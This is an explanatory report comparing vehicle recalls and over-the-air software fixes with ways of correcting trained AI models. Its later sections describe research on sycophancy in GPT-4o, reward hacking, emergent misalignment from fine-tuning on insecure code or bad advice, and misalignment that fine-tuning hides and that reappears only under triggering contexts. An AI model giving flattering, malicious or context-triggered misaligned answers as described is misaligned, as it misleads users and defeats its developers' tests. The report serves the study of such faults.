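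The age of the car affects the repair rate most. The rate is generally around 87% for vehicles up to three years old. Their owners still visit dealers for servicing and warranty work, and the dealers know how to contact them. Older cars have often changed owners. In older recall campaigns, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles change owner or address every year, and one manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not have been receiving its notices.

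Even owners who have been reached may not get the repair. In a 2018 survey about the recall of Takata air bags, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting a repair. The inflators in these air bags could explode and spray metal into the car, but many of the owners interviewed thought the bags might merely fail to inflate, or that a seat belt would protect them.

NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) finds that about 80% of vehicles get the repair when the maker can offer it within 60 days of reporting the defect, but only about 50% when the remedy takes a year. Part of the difference may have causes other than delay, since the Takata recalls involved old cars as well as a severe shortage of parts. But owners who hear about a danger and then learn that no repair is available may well lose interest. If so, a delay before release prolongs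 the fault in every car and also increases the number of cars that never get the repair.

Governments can raise the repair rate by making repairs compulsory. United States federal law does not require owners to have recalled cars repaired, and used-car dealers may sell them unrepaired. Australia temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata air bags, and makers there reached a repair rate of 99.9%. NHTSA warns that a registration ban would most affect people with few other ways to travel and owners of older cars, who tend to have lower incomes. Aviation regulators can go further than refusing registration. In November 2025, they ordered airlines to correct affected Airbus A320s before their next flight.

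### What over-the-air delivery changes

NHTSA officials told GAO that recalls with over-the-air remedies have "very high completion rates" because owners have to do so little. The agency's two studies of completion rates do not give a separate figure for these recalls, but makers' quarterly reports on individual recalls show how widely the updates were installed. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) covers a Tesla recall for weak safeguards against misuse of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V589* (2025) and *Recall Quarterly Report 24V589* (2026) cover the early and later progress of a General Motors recall for anti-lock brakes that could detect wheel slip on a dry road and lose stopping power. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V585* (2026) covers a recall by the electric carmaker Rivian for hands-free driving software that could misidentify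 other vehicles.

| Recall | Vehicles | First quarterly report | Latest report | Not yet remedied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Autopilot | 2,031,220 | 89.7% (March 2024) | 98.8% (December 2025) | 23,728 |
| General Motors, brakes | 21,469 | 84.3% (September 2024) | 99.2% (June 2026) | 165 |
| Rivian, hands-free driving | 24,214 | 99.6% (December 2025) | 99.7% (June 2026) | 64 |

By their fifth quarterly reports, the Tesla and General Motors recalls, both delivered over the air, had each fixed 98.4% of the affected cars. NHTSA found that major carmakers' recalls from 2010 to 2022 averaged 61% at the same point. Much of that gap reflects the age of the cars, so the usual 87% for young vehicles is a fairer comparison. The over-the-air recalls left 1.6% of cars unrepaired, less than an eighth of the 13% usually left among young vehicles.

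Three recalls are a small sample, and NHTSA's *2025 Annual Recall Completion Rates* cautions against comparing rates across recalls or makers. Workshop recalls at the same companies show how widely rates can vary. A Tesla recall for incorrect air bags had reached only 147 of 194 cars after eight quarterly reports, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V743* (2026). At Rivian, however, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 22V744* (2025) shows that 12,165 of 12,212 vehicles had received a physical repair to the steering. The other 47 had been scrapped, stolen or exported, or Rivian could not reach their owners. A company with fairly new cars and good contact details for their owners can apparently repair close to 100% of them, even when the work requires a workshop visit.

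A software fix can also take a long time to reach people. TechRadar's *GM issues recall for almost 70,000 EVs* describes the remedy for another braking fault as "a simple over-the-air fix", but Ford's remedy for a frozen or blank rear-view camera image was less simple. Ford recalled 1,076,138 vehicles, from the Mustang to large vans. It released the software in phases, by model and model year, and offered it both over the air and at dealers, as TruckCodex's *Recall 25V315000* explains. About a year after Ford reported the defect, the completion rate was 76%, according to *Rearview camera image may not display*, a summary of NHTSA's data. Some of the remaining vehicles may have been waiting for Ford to finish the software for their model. Ford (2026) has since announced an over-the-air remedy for about 4.4 million vehicles with a faulty trailer module. Owners can instead have a technician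 visit them or go to a dealer.

### Why private fleets stop short of 100%

A private owner can usually refuse or postpone an update. General Motors' *Driver Information Center Messaging for Over-The-Air Update* reproduces the screens for the brake recall. Only owners who had accepted the company's terms and conditions could get the update over the air. An on-screen message warned them that installation would take up to 15 minutes, during which they could not drive and the door locks and windows might not work. They could choose "Remind Me Later" instead of "Install Update". If they declined the update, they could no longer install it themselves and had to contact a dealer.

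Asking owners first makes sense because a car that disabled itself without warning could strand somebody in an emergency, and the screens told owners not to lock anyone inside. But each question lets some owners put the update off. According to General Motors' first report, submitted six weeks after it began notifying owners, about one car in six still lacked the update. Most of these owners installed it over the following months.

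A car in an underground garage may also have no signal to receive an update, and an old car may have no working modem. Many older cars permanently lost their data connection when US mobile operators shut down their 3G networks in 2022. Completion rates for over-the-air remedies therefore also fall with a car's age, though more because of its hardware than because of outdated addresses.

Some of the 23,728 Teslas without the update have probably been scrapped. NHTSA's completion rate excludes vehicles that the maker reports as exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable, so a recall can reach 100% without a repair to every car. Tesla reported no such vehicles for its Autopilot recall, but it is hard to believe that none of the two million cars was scrapped or exported in two years.

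Even so, a small unremedied share of a big fleet can mean a lot of exposure. If the quarterly figures are for the last day of each quarter and the number of unremedied Teslas fell steadily in between, Teslas spent about 37 million vehicle-days without the update between the end of March 2024 and the end of December 2025. That is about 240 times the exposure from Waymo's school bus fault, although the faults differ too much for the ratio to measure harm. In the last quarter of 2025, the number of remedied Teslas rose by only 1,858. At that pace, updating the remaining cars would take more than three years.

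Waymo updated all 1,212 of its cars because it made, owned and operated them. It did not need anyone's consent, its cars return to depots with network access, and it can keep a car out of service until the new software is installed. It also knows which cars it has scrapped. An airline or a rental company has some of these advantages. A company that sells robots to households has none of them unless it keeps the right to install updates without asking.

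### Copies that the maker cannot reach

The developer of an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download, can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on anybody else's computer. Many people use open models through hosting companies, which can switch all their customers to the new version. Those who run the model themselves have to choose to replace it, and someone who likes the faulty behaviour has no reason to. Many also fine-tune the model, and would have to repeat that training on the new version to benefit from the correction. Nobody keeps a register of the copies, so nobody can calculate what share of them has been replaced.

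Withdrawing such a model has little effect on existing copies. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a public collection of image links included links to child sexual abuse material. Developers had used the collection to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers recommended that sites stop distributing models based on its version 1.5 unless they had safety measures. In August 2024 the company Runway, which had published the best-known copy of version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Other users still had the file, and one group put a replacement copy on the same site, so the removal made the model only a little less convenient to find.

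Some customers of closed models also prevent updates, at least for a time. OpenAI lets software developers pin their applications to a dated version of a model, which keeps the same weights until the company retires it. Developers do this because an unexpected change in the model's answers could break their product. A company that had pinned an earlier version of GPT-4o would have avoided the sycophantic update of April 2025, but it would also have gone without any later improvements until it switched versions. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, OpenAI can shut down the old version. It normally gives customers notice first, so a known fault can stay in use during the notice period.

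Robots without a network connection, like the Patriot battery at Dhahran, have to be updated on site. Many factories keep their robots off the internet to protect them from intruders, and a technician installs new software during planned maintenance. The maker may not know which version each robot runs. It may also go out of business. Embodied, which made a companion robot for children called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing, which meant the robots would lose the servers they depended on. Embodied later offered a final update that let owners connect their robots to their own servers, but after that no company remained to issue further fixes.

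### When users want the old version back

Although OpenAI could reach every copy of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, it took half a year to withdraw the model. When it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the menu of models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers to less than 6% of prompts designed to provoke flattery, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some described GPT-4o as a friend or partner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days and also made GPT-5 warmer.

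OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after the first attempt, and users protested again. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. Developers could still use it through OpenAI's programming interface.

The protesters objected to losing more than flattery. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in style and ability, and some people had built their writing or their work around the old model. A narrower correction might have met less resistance. In April 2025 OpenAI had rolled back the sycophantic version within about a day, and few users fought to keep it. They had known it for less than a week, whereas many had talked to GPT-4o for over a year by August. People probably become more attached to a model the more they use it, which makes a late correction harder to carry out than an early one. Some of the people most attached to GPT-4o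 may also have been those most at risk from its agreeable manner, so OpenAI could not treat demand for the old model as evidence that it was safe.

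## How often a fix to program code fails or causes a new fault

By June 2026, General Motors' brake update for the Cadillac Lyriq had reached nearly all the recalled cars. Four months later, the company announced that the same cars needed another one. A high completion rate shows that most units have installed a fix, but it doesn't show that the fix works.

A fix can fail because engineers miss the cause. They remove a symptom, or change something that only looked responsible, and the fault comes back. A fix can also cover only some of the conditions that trigger the fault. After crashes in glare and poor visibility, Tesla updated the part of its self-driving software that detects when the cameras cannot see well. According to NHTSA, Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in 3 of the 9 incidents the agency had identified. The fault reappears in both kinds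 of failure, so they can be hard to tell apart from outside.

A fix can also break something else. In January 2020, General Motors recalled 148,055 pickup trucks because an error in the new brake software they had received could disable the electronic brake assist, according to the recall summary *General Motors, Llc*.

### Measured rates

*How Do Fixes Become Bugs* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined a sample of fixes to Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system that had been in development for 12 years. The sample covered only bugs found after release, so it is a better guide to deployed machines than a study that includes bugs caught during development. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes, depending on the system, were incorrect and affected users. The true share was probably higher, because the researchers could not count bad fixes that nobody had noticed yet.

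Fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of parts of a program that run at once, had the highest failure rate, with 39% incorrect. Robots have many such parts because they read sensors, plan and control motors at the same time. Inexperience with the code also seems to have contributed, since developers who had never worked on the files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes.

The software consultant Capers Jones, quoted in the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), gave a lower figure. He estimated that about 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, and that the share had exceeded 20% in very complex, badly structured programs. His estimate doesn't include repairs that simply fail to fix the old defect.

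The FDA examined 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those 242 (79%), a change made to the software after the device first went on sale had introduced the defect. The share of all changes that introduced a defect cannot be calculated from these figures, because the FDA did not count the changes that caused no recall. Many of the changes may also have been new features rather than fixes.

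All these numbers reflect how people wrote software 15 to 30 years ago. Many teams now run automatic tests on every change, and AI writes much of the code. In 2025, You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu checked fixes written by three AI tools for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. All the fixes had passed the benchmark's tests, but 7.8% failed the developers' full set of tests, and 29.6% behaved differently from the human fix in at least some situations. On inspection, more than a quarter of those that behaved differently were definitely wrong.

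These percentages are not comparable with the operating-system figures, because no maintainer had reviewed the AI-written fixes and no user had installed them. AI models have also improved a great deal since then, so current ones may well make fewer errors. But the three researchers found a weakness in how fixes are checked, which is that a fix that passes the available tests may still be wrong in a situation no test covers, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

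### The brakes of the Cadillac Lyriq

Anti-lock brakes keep a wheel from locking by briefly releasing its brake when it turns too slowly for the speed of the car. The software works with a quantity called slip:

s = (v − ωr) / v

Here ω is how fast the wheel rotates, r is its radius and v is the software's estimate of the car's speed, known as the reference speed. A wheel that rolls freely has a slip of about 0, and a locked wheel has a slip of 1. It is difficult to determine v because the software has to work it out largely from the wheels themselves. If the car and its wheels are moving at 10 mph but the estimate jumps to 15 mph, the calculated slip is (15 − 10) / 15, or 0.33, and the software releases the brake on a wheel that is gripping the road well.

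General Motors first learned of a possible problem from a complaint in October 2023. Reports of two minor accidents followed in February and March 2024. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-589* (2024), the company's investigators found that the anti-lock system could wrongly activate on a dry road below 25 mph. If the wheels then moved in a particular sequence, the software kept releasing the brakes. The update corrected what General Motors called "a false wheel slippage detection".

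In April 2026 a General Motors technical expert raised the issue again through an internal safety-reporting programme, after a 2024 Lyriq had hit a garage at low speed (Abraham, 2026, *GM Recalls 67,380 EVs Including The Cadillac Lyriq And Chevy Blazer EV*). Engineers reproduced the fault, and the company filed a second recall on 29 October (Tobias, 2026, *GM Recalls Over 67,000 Cadillac and Chevrolet EVs Over Software Glitch*). The recall covers 67,380 vehicles of four models. By then the company knew of 24 complaints, including 20 minor accidents and two claims of minor injury.

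This time the descriptions trace the fault further back. Honda has recalled 14,648 Acura ZDXs, which share the Chevrolet Blazer EV's technology, for the same problem. Its recall report, quoted in Jalopnik's *Acura ZDX Recalled For Temporary Loss Of Braking Like Its GM Brethren*, attributes the problem to the calculation of the reference speed. This speed estimate can become unstable when a driver brakes lightly in a turn, crosses a bump, and releases the brake pedal and presses it again. The software may then classify the wheels as being in "deep slip" and reduce the brake pressure. Normal braking returns the next time the driver presses the pedal.

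Motor1's *GM Recalls 67,000 Chevy Blazer EVs And Cadillac Lyriqs Over Dangerous Brake* reports that the Lyriqs from the first recall, nearly a third of the new total, need the new software too. The first fix may have addressed only one cause of a false reading, or it may have dealt with the false reading without fixing the unstable speed estimate behind it. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right, or how many of the 24 complaints came from cars with the first update. The complaints go back to February 2024, before that update existed. The new software for the 2023 and 2024 Lyriqs was not ready when GM announced the recall.

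When a fault is this rare, a partial fix can look like a complete one. General Motors had received three reports in the ten months before the first recall. If its update had removed only half the danger, the company could have expected 1.5 reports over the next ten months. Assuming the events were independent, the chance of receiving no reports in that time would have been e^(−1.5), or 22%. Even with a useless update, it would have been 5%. Engineers therefore cannot rely on field reports to confirm such a fix quickly. They need to reproduce the fault on a test track or in simulation, which requires knowing which combination of turn, bump and pedal to try.

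### Tesla's Autopilot remedy

Tesla's recall of December 2023 was a less direct correction. The update was meant to make drivers keep watching the road, as they must while Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes, most of which fell into three types or proved irrelevant. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) lists 211 crashes in which the front of the car hit something in its path, 13 of them fatal. In another 145, the car lost its grip on a slippery surface. In 111, the driver had apparently turned off the automatic steering by accident while the cruise control stayed on.

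As a remedy, Tesla enlarged the warnings on some models, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and made the attention checks stricter near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added a setting that turns off cruise control as well when a driver accidentally overrides the steering, so that the car slows noticeably.

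On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough (NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024)). It had identified 20 crashes in cars with the update installed, of which nine were frontal collisions, six were losses of grip and five were accidental overrides (NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024)). The agency had also tested cars with the cabin camera covered and found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

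Two other details suggest the remedy covered only part of the problem. The new steering setting was off by default on cars already on the road. Owners had to turn it on in a menu and could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla's high completion rate therefore includes cars in which one of the five parts may never have operated. None of the five parts dealt directly with slippery roads, either. Tesla had released a separate update to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, and NHTSA asked why Tesla had left it out of the recall. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Tesla had attempted "the least possible remedy" (Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*).

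The 20 crashes alone do not prove him right. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types in the year to August 2023, or 18 a month. The 20 crashes happened in the four and a half months after the recall, a much lower rate of between four and five a month. But the two rates are not comparable, because the later count was preliminary and covered only cars with the update, which many cars did not get until weeks or months after the recall. Some drivers may also have switched from Autopilot to Tesla's more advanced system. A proper comparison requires crashes per mile driven on Autopilot, with and without the update, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage needed to calculate this.

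It is unclear whether the Autopilot inquiry is still open. In August 2024, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla more time for some of its answers. In late April 2026, Money Talks News' *Tesla Model Y Probe Ends. What It Means for Buyers, Stock Prices* (2026) listed five open federal investigations into Tesla, and this inquiry was not among them. But the list also left out an investigation into failing power steering that NHTSA did not close until June, so the omission is weak evidence that the Autopilot inquiry has ended.

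That steering investigation ended better for Tesla. The company had changed its software to keep a voltage surge from damaging a circuit board, and NHTSA found that complaints fell after the release, according to The EV Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla power steering investigation*. Successful fixes like this one attract little attention, while a remedy that seems to have failed may lead to a new investigation, so well-known cases, including Waymo's incidents after its remedies, are a poor basis for estimating how often fixes fail.

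### How many attempts a correction takes

Suppose that each fix fails with probability q, and that engineers try again until one works. The chance that they need exactly k attempts is q^(k−1) × (1 − q), and the expected number of attempts is

1 / (1 − q)

The chance of needing at least three attempts is q². The older estimates give these results:

| Estimate of q | Expected attempts | Chance of needing three or more |
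|---|---|---|
| 7% (Jones, new defects only) | 1.08 | 0.5% |
| 14.8% (Yin and colleagues, lowest) | 1.17 | 2.2% |
| 24.4% (Yin and colleagues, highest) | 1.32 | 6.0% |
| 39% (Yin and colleagues, concurrency bugs) | 1.64 | 15.2% |

By this arithmetic, most corrections should work the first time and very few should need many attempts. Tesla nevertheless released six updates for Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone, before NHTSA closed an investigation into it in April 2026 (*Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026)). Even at a failure rate of 24.4%, fewer than one fault in a thousand would need six attempts. The formula applies to one fault at a time, and Tesla was more likely correcting several. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature after software* mentions improvements for blocked cameras, obstacles and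 moving gates.

It also assumes that q is the same for every fault and every attempt. Engineers may learn from a failed fix, which would lower q the next time. But a failed fix also suggests that the fault is hard. If half of all faults are easy, with a 5% chance that a fix fails, and half are hard, with a 40% chance, the first fix fails 22.5% of the time. Eight in nine of the faults that remain are hard, so the second fix fails 36% of the time. Evidence from Linux supports this. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examined cases in which the fix for one regression caused another, whose fix could cause a third. Bugs in such chains took 2.4 times as long to fix as isolated ones.

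Another assumption is that a failed fix leaves exactly one fault to correct. A fix that fails and also adds a new fault leaves two. The expected total number of fixes is then 1 / (1 − m), where m is the average number of faults that remain or appear after each fix. If m reaches 1, the expected number of fixes is infinite. For a neural network, m may be hard to estimate because the side effects of a fix are easy to miss.

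Finally, the formula gives the number of attempts but not the time between them. At a failure rate of 20%, a correction takes an average of 1.25 attempts. If every failed fix stayed in service for 27 months, the time between General Motors' two brake recalls, the extra 0.25 attempts would add about 200 days with a fault to the average correction. If engineers replaced every failed fix after eight weeks, roughly as long as Waymo took with its school bus hotfix, the addition would be 14 days.

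## Correcting the behaviour of a trained model

Honda traced the Acura's braking fault to one calculation, the estimate of the car's speed. A developer whose chatbot gives dangerous medical advice usually can't trace the fault to a single calculation. To produce each word, a neural network turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the results. Every weight affects a vast number of unrelated answers, so changing one to improve one answer also alters others, and nobody can tell which ones by looking at the weight.

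Activations are somewhat easier to interpret. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had learned to give malicious answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. From 2.1 million features in one layer, they picked out the ten that most strongly controlled the malicious behaviour. One of these, which they named the "toxic persona", responded mainly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it to the normal model's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the malicious versions' activations made such answers less common.

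Such a feature is closer to a faulty line of code than anything in the weights is. But a feature is a pattern across many activations, which many weights produce together. The researchers also already knew what misbehaviour to look for.

### Instructions and filters

New instructions in a system prompt, like those OpenAI used to reduce GPT-4o's flattery, take effect within hours in every conversation that uses the prompt. They do not affect downloaded copies, or products whose makers write their own system prompts. The tendency that caused the fault remains in the weights, so the fault can reappear when a long conversation or an unusual request causes the model to stop following the instructions. The instructions also apply in conversations that had nothing wrong with them, which is how the length limit in Claude Code's prompt lowered its performance.

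Filters made of fixed text patterns are about as quick to deploy, while those that need training take longer. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi reviews the safety report on Google's model of that name. The filters listed there include text patterns, classifiers that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable, probes of the model's internal state, and monitors that read its written reasoning. Filters mostly catch the kinds of content their makers had in mind, and they cannot replace the bad answers they block with good ones.

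Filters also block some harmless requests, and when harmful requests are rare, a filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. The developer can make the filter less strict, but it will then miss more harmful requests.

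### Fine-tuning on corrected examples

To remove a tendency from the weights, developers usually fine-tune the model. They collect prompts that bring out the fault, write or generate a better answer to each, and train the model on the pairs. At each step, the training program takes a few pairs and calculates the loss L, which is high when the model gives the better answers a low probability. It works out how L would change if each weight w changed slightly, and then adjusts all the weights at once:

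w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program changes whichever weights will make the better answers more likely, including weights that other behaviour depends on, without anyone choosing them.

Developers often freeze a model's original weights and train only a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Training on a few hundred examples can take less than an hour, so most of the delay comes from collecting the examples and testing the result. A company that hosts its own model can then switch every user to the new version, and a robot maker can send the adapter to its fleet as a fairly small file.

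Fine-tuning tends to miss situations that differ from the training examples, and it can make a different fault worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested fine-tuning methods that take their target answers from the model's own output, so nobody has to write them. The researchers deliberately gave models a fault and then applied the methods. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring of a task, in 80% of runs. But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, reducing it in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. If a model flatters most of the time, its most consistent answers will be flattering, so training it on them may strengthen the habit.

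### Editing weights directly

Weight editing aims at a single fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues published one of the best-known methods, ROME, in 2022. It treats one matrix of weights, W, in a middle layer as a lookup table. The activations that represent a subject, such as a company, form a key k, and the product Wk carries what the model associates with that subject. To change a fact about the subject with key k\*, the method finds a value v\* that leads the model to the desired answer and calculates new weights:

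W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer normally receives, and including it keeps the effect on them small. With the new weights, k\* gives v\*, as intended. The output for any other key k moves in the same direction, multiplied by

s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The factor s is 1 for the edited subject and close to 0 for a subject whose key has little in common with it.

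An edit therefore affects questions with similar internal keys, which may not be the questions whose answers should logically change. Suppose an engineer edits the model to say that Jones, not Smith, runs a certain company. When asked "Where does Jones work?", the model may still name Jones's old employer, because the question has a different subject and so a different key. Cohen and colleagues built a test of such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and found that prominent editing methods often failed it.

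An edit can also change knowledge it was not meant to affect. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes these changes mainly to correlations inside the model. That fits the formula, since a large s for an unrelated subject changes the answers about it. Researchers were still working on the problem in June 2026 (*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*).

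A single edit takes little computation, and a company can deploy the edited weights like any other new set of weights. The method is better suited to correcting a wrong fact than a bad habit, because it relies on a key derived from the fact's subject, and a habit such as flattery has no subject.

### Retraining

If developers can trace a fault to the training data, they can remove the cause and retrain the model, but for a large model this is the slowest correction. An analyst in Business Standard's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* estimated that a training run for a leading Google model can cost as much as $400 million. Gemini 4 Argon's knowledge ends in March 2026 and its safety report came out in October, which roughly indicates how long the later training and testing take. Developers therefore tend to leave such corrections for the next model. They can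 also return to a partly trained version and repeat only the later stages, but this leaves any fault that the early stages introduced. The networks in cars and robots are usually smaller and cheaper to retrain.

If the developers misjudge which data caused the fault, the retrained model will probably learn the fault again. Retraining can also change any of the model's behaviour, including answers that the old model got right.

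### Negative flips

A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, introduced the negative flip rate as a measure of regression:

NFR = (inputs the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong) / (all test inputs)

The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate (the share of inputs that only the new model gets right) minus the negative flip rate (the share that only the old model gets right), so a small net improvement can result from many corrections and almost as many new errors.

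Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92% but breaks 3% of inputs that the old model handled correctly. It must then have fixed another 5%. Out of 100,000 requests a day, the update fixes 5,000 and breaks 3,000. The new model makes 8,000 errors a day, so more than a third of its errors are new. The developer measures a gain of two percentage points, but a customer whose product depends on some of the 3,000 broken requests sees only that the product has stopped working. Any other customer who sends the same requests will have the same problem.

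Flips occur even when nobody intends to change anything. Yan and colleagues compared two image-recognition networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of them. Replacing one with the other would produce a negative flip rate of about 5.2%, assuming the flips split evenly. In another experiment, the researchers trained a smaller network twice and tried several ways to reduce the flips:

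| Training of the new model | Error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| More weight on images the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Imitating the old model, especially where it was right | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Averaging many networks, for both old and new | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Imitation removed almost two thirds of the negative flips but slightly increased the total number of errors. Averaging worked best but needed about 16 times as many weights, which is too many for most products.

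An update can also make a model less secure on particular inputs. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the measure to inputs where the old model resisted deliberate manipulation and the new one does not.

Xie and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), and work on reducing flips continues, for example in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). Flips are harder to count in a chatbot than in an image classifier because a question may have many acceptable answers and the chatbot chooses its words partly at random. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, asking it twice will produce a right answer followed by a wrong one in 9% of cases (0.9 × 0.1), even without an update. To distinguish flips caused by an update from those caused by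 chance, a tester has to ask both versions each question many times and compare how often they answer correctly.

### How far narrow training spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

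Wang and colleagues got the same effect with incorrect advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 examples for each. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. How often such answers appear depends on the model and the training data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%.

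Careless correction data could therefore do harm well beyond the subject it covers. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, models became misaligned when a quarter of the health examples gave subtly wrong advice, while for code three quarters of the examples had to be bad. At 5% bad data, the models still passed the test for malicious answers, but the toxic persona feature was already more active.

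The effects of good data spread just as easily. Wang and colleagues took the model that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 120 examples, a fiftieth of the number that had caused the problem, 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, a single ambiguous case. When they used a similar amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5% of its answers were still misaligned, although the advice had nothing to do with programming.

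However, the health advice did less to correct the original fault. At the end of training, the model trained on it was still more likely to write insecure code than the model trained on secure code. Some other bad behaviours in a broader test also stayed above their original level in the time the researchers allowed. The researchers limited their conclusion about light fine-tuning to emergent misalignment.

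They suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many sorts of characters from its original training text, some of them malicious. Training on bad answers makes a malicious character more prominent, because such a character would give those answers, and the model picks up the character's other habits too. A few good examples may then be enough to make the character less prominent again. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the text most closely linked to the features behind misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

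### Suppressing the features behind a fault

If a feature controls misbehaviour, engineers can try to suppress it by changing the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. Vetter and colleagues steered individual features in four open-weight models. They made models that had behaved well give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases, and brought the rate of such answers in misaligned models almost back to its original level.

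Steering the misaligned Llama model towards honesty worked less well. It cut misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. But on a separate honesty test, the model's score rose from 46.2% to at least 74.6%, above the 56.3% it had scored before the bad training. A developer who ran only the honesty test would have concluded that the steered model was better than the original.

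Suppression during training can also wear off. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes training a model on bad data while penalising it for activating features linked to misalignment. This worked at first, but after prolonged training the misbehaviour gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. The model may have come to represent the same behaviour through other features, or the meaning of the penalised features may have shifted.

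Suppression can even increase misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that steering a model away from the malicious persona during training raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, while steering it in a random direction lowered misalignment. Perhaps the training compensated by pushing the weights harder towards the persona, and the effect showed once the steering stopped. The experiment used a small model and only one training run for each condition, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

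### Corrections that hide a fault

Most of these experiments test the model with ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, changed the questions to resemble the bad training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time when asked the same about a fishing trip.

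In another experiment they mixed insecure code with helpful answers to ordinary questions. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, and the newer GPT-4.1 to no more than 2.1%. The researchers then added an instruction to format the answer as Python code. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

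They also tried the correction that had worked well for Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning on good data after the bad. The models could then pass the standard test, but prompts with hints of programming still produced misaligned answers, even after 10,000 good examples. Wang and colleagues' correction, which used 120 examples, may therefore have removed less misalignment than it seemed to. They tested it with fairly general questions, which would not reveal a fault that appears only in certain contexts.

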